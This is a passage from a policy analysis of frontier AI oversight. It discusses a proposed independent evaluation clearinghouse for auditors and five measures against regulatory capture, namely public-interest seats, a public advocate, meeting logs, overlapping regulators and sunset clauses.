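Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee could break them while trying to help an evaluator. Outsiders do not know what the researchers shared, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but this protection does not cover conversations with private evaluators. A contract between developer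 and evaluator could list which staff may speak freely and about what.

### The proposed evaluation clearinghouse

The White House accord of September 2026 committed six companies to hiring outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could choose an auditor that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. The criticism is valid, although Avani Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications that it already meets.

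In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. It would collect fees from AI companies that opted in, use the money to support auditors, and assign auditors to companies. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that private auditors under government oversight are needed partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence.

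The proposal includes neutral assignment and pooled payment, two of the three main changes that worked in Gujarat, so it has better evidence than most ideas for AI oversight. To get the full benefit, the clearinghouse should also have a second team repeat a random sample of audits and publish how often the results differ.

Voluntary participation is the plan's biggest weakness. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out of the clearinghouse, whereas factories in Gujarat could not avoid an audit. The government could discourage developers from staying out by buying models only from participants, or Congress could require every large developer to join.

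Assigning auditors at random also requires a large enough pool of them. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance firms understand a company's internal controls, and neither is automatically qualified to do the other's work. If only three organisations can test a model for biological dangers, each will examine the same few developers repeatedly. An auditor might then go easy on Halden to avoid a difficult relationship, even though Halden doesn't choose its auditors. Steady funding could bring in more auditors, but that would take several years.

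Under *Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse if that person had the power to accredit and discipline auditors. A loyal replacement could then accredit friendly firms or send a hostile auditor to a disfavoured company. A public lottery would prevent anyone from manipulating assignments, but accreditation would still require judgement.

A private alternative would be less vulnerable to pressure from the president but more vulnerable to pressure from industry. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a pooled fund that an independent nonprofit would run, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors share costs. Industry would help decide who qualifies as an assessor. Large developers could use that role to exclude their harshest critics, so developers should have no more votes than universities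 and civil society groups.

### Five other ways to divide power

Governments can also give outsiders a formal role in oversight, or limit how long any one body's decisions last. Each measure has a drawback, and an industry or a politician could capture any of them.

| Measure | Main cost | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Seat for public-interest groups | Slower negotiations, and more people with access to secrets | A company funds the group, or an official picks an ally |
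| Public advocate | Salaries and longer proceedings | The government appoints a weak advocate or closes the office |
| Meeting log | Staff time, and fewer confidential tips | Officials write vague entries or use private calls |
| Overlapping regulators | Duplicate tests and conflicting orders | Companies move to the most lenient regulator |
| Sunset clause | Legislators' time, and uncertainty for companies | Opponents only have to block renewal |

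In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group three rights: to see all the information the regulator has, to take part in its negotiations with companies, and to sue or prosecute on the same terms as the regulator. A company that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group too. Because the group might also be captured, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its seat. With frontier AI, the choice of group would be political. An organisation worried about engineered pandemics and one worried about discrimination would press for different tests, and neither could see classified results without a security clearance.

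A public advocate is an official whose job is to argue for the public before a regulator. Many American states employ one to oppose increases in electricity prices. An advocate for AI safety could hire engineers and challenge a decision to approve Halden's model, which few citizens could afford to do. But such an office needs politicians' support to survive. New Jersey set up a Department of the Public Advocate in 1974, abolished it in 1994, restored it about a decade later and abolished it again in 2010.

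Meeting logs are the cheapest of the five measures. In many proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission, anyone who makes an argument to officials in private must file a public summary, usually within two business days. A similar rule for frontier AI would let critics answer a company's arguments before officials decided. The log could leave out technical secrets, but it should record what the company asked for, because an entry such as "discussed AI policy" would reveal almost nothing.

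Overlapping regulators make it harder to capture oversight as a whole. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied American banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn, on a fixed schedule. They found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, so a second inspector noticed or reported problems that the first had not. The benefit disappears if companies can choose between the two. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency in March 2007, shortly before the housing market collapsed.

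A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. It removes outdated rules but, like an expiry date on a safe harbour, gives the industry repeated chances to attack rules. If an industry had an 80% chance of blocking each renewal, and the votes were independent, a rule would survive two renewals only 4% of the time. Real renewals are usually easier to win, since companies have already paid to comply and voters may have come to expect the protection.

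Sunset clauses work better for officials' emergency powers than for companies' basic duties. If the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model expired after three years, the government would have to show Congress how it had used the power before getting it back. If the duty to report safety incidents expired, developers could stop reporting without persuading anyone. For such duties, Congress could require a review by a fixed date and keep the existing rule in force until it passed a new one.
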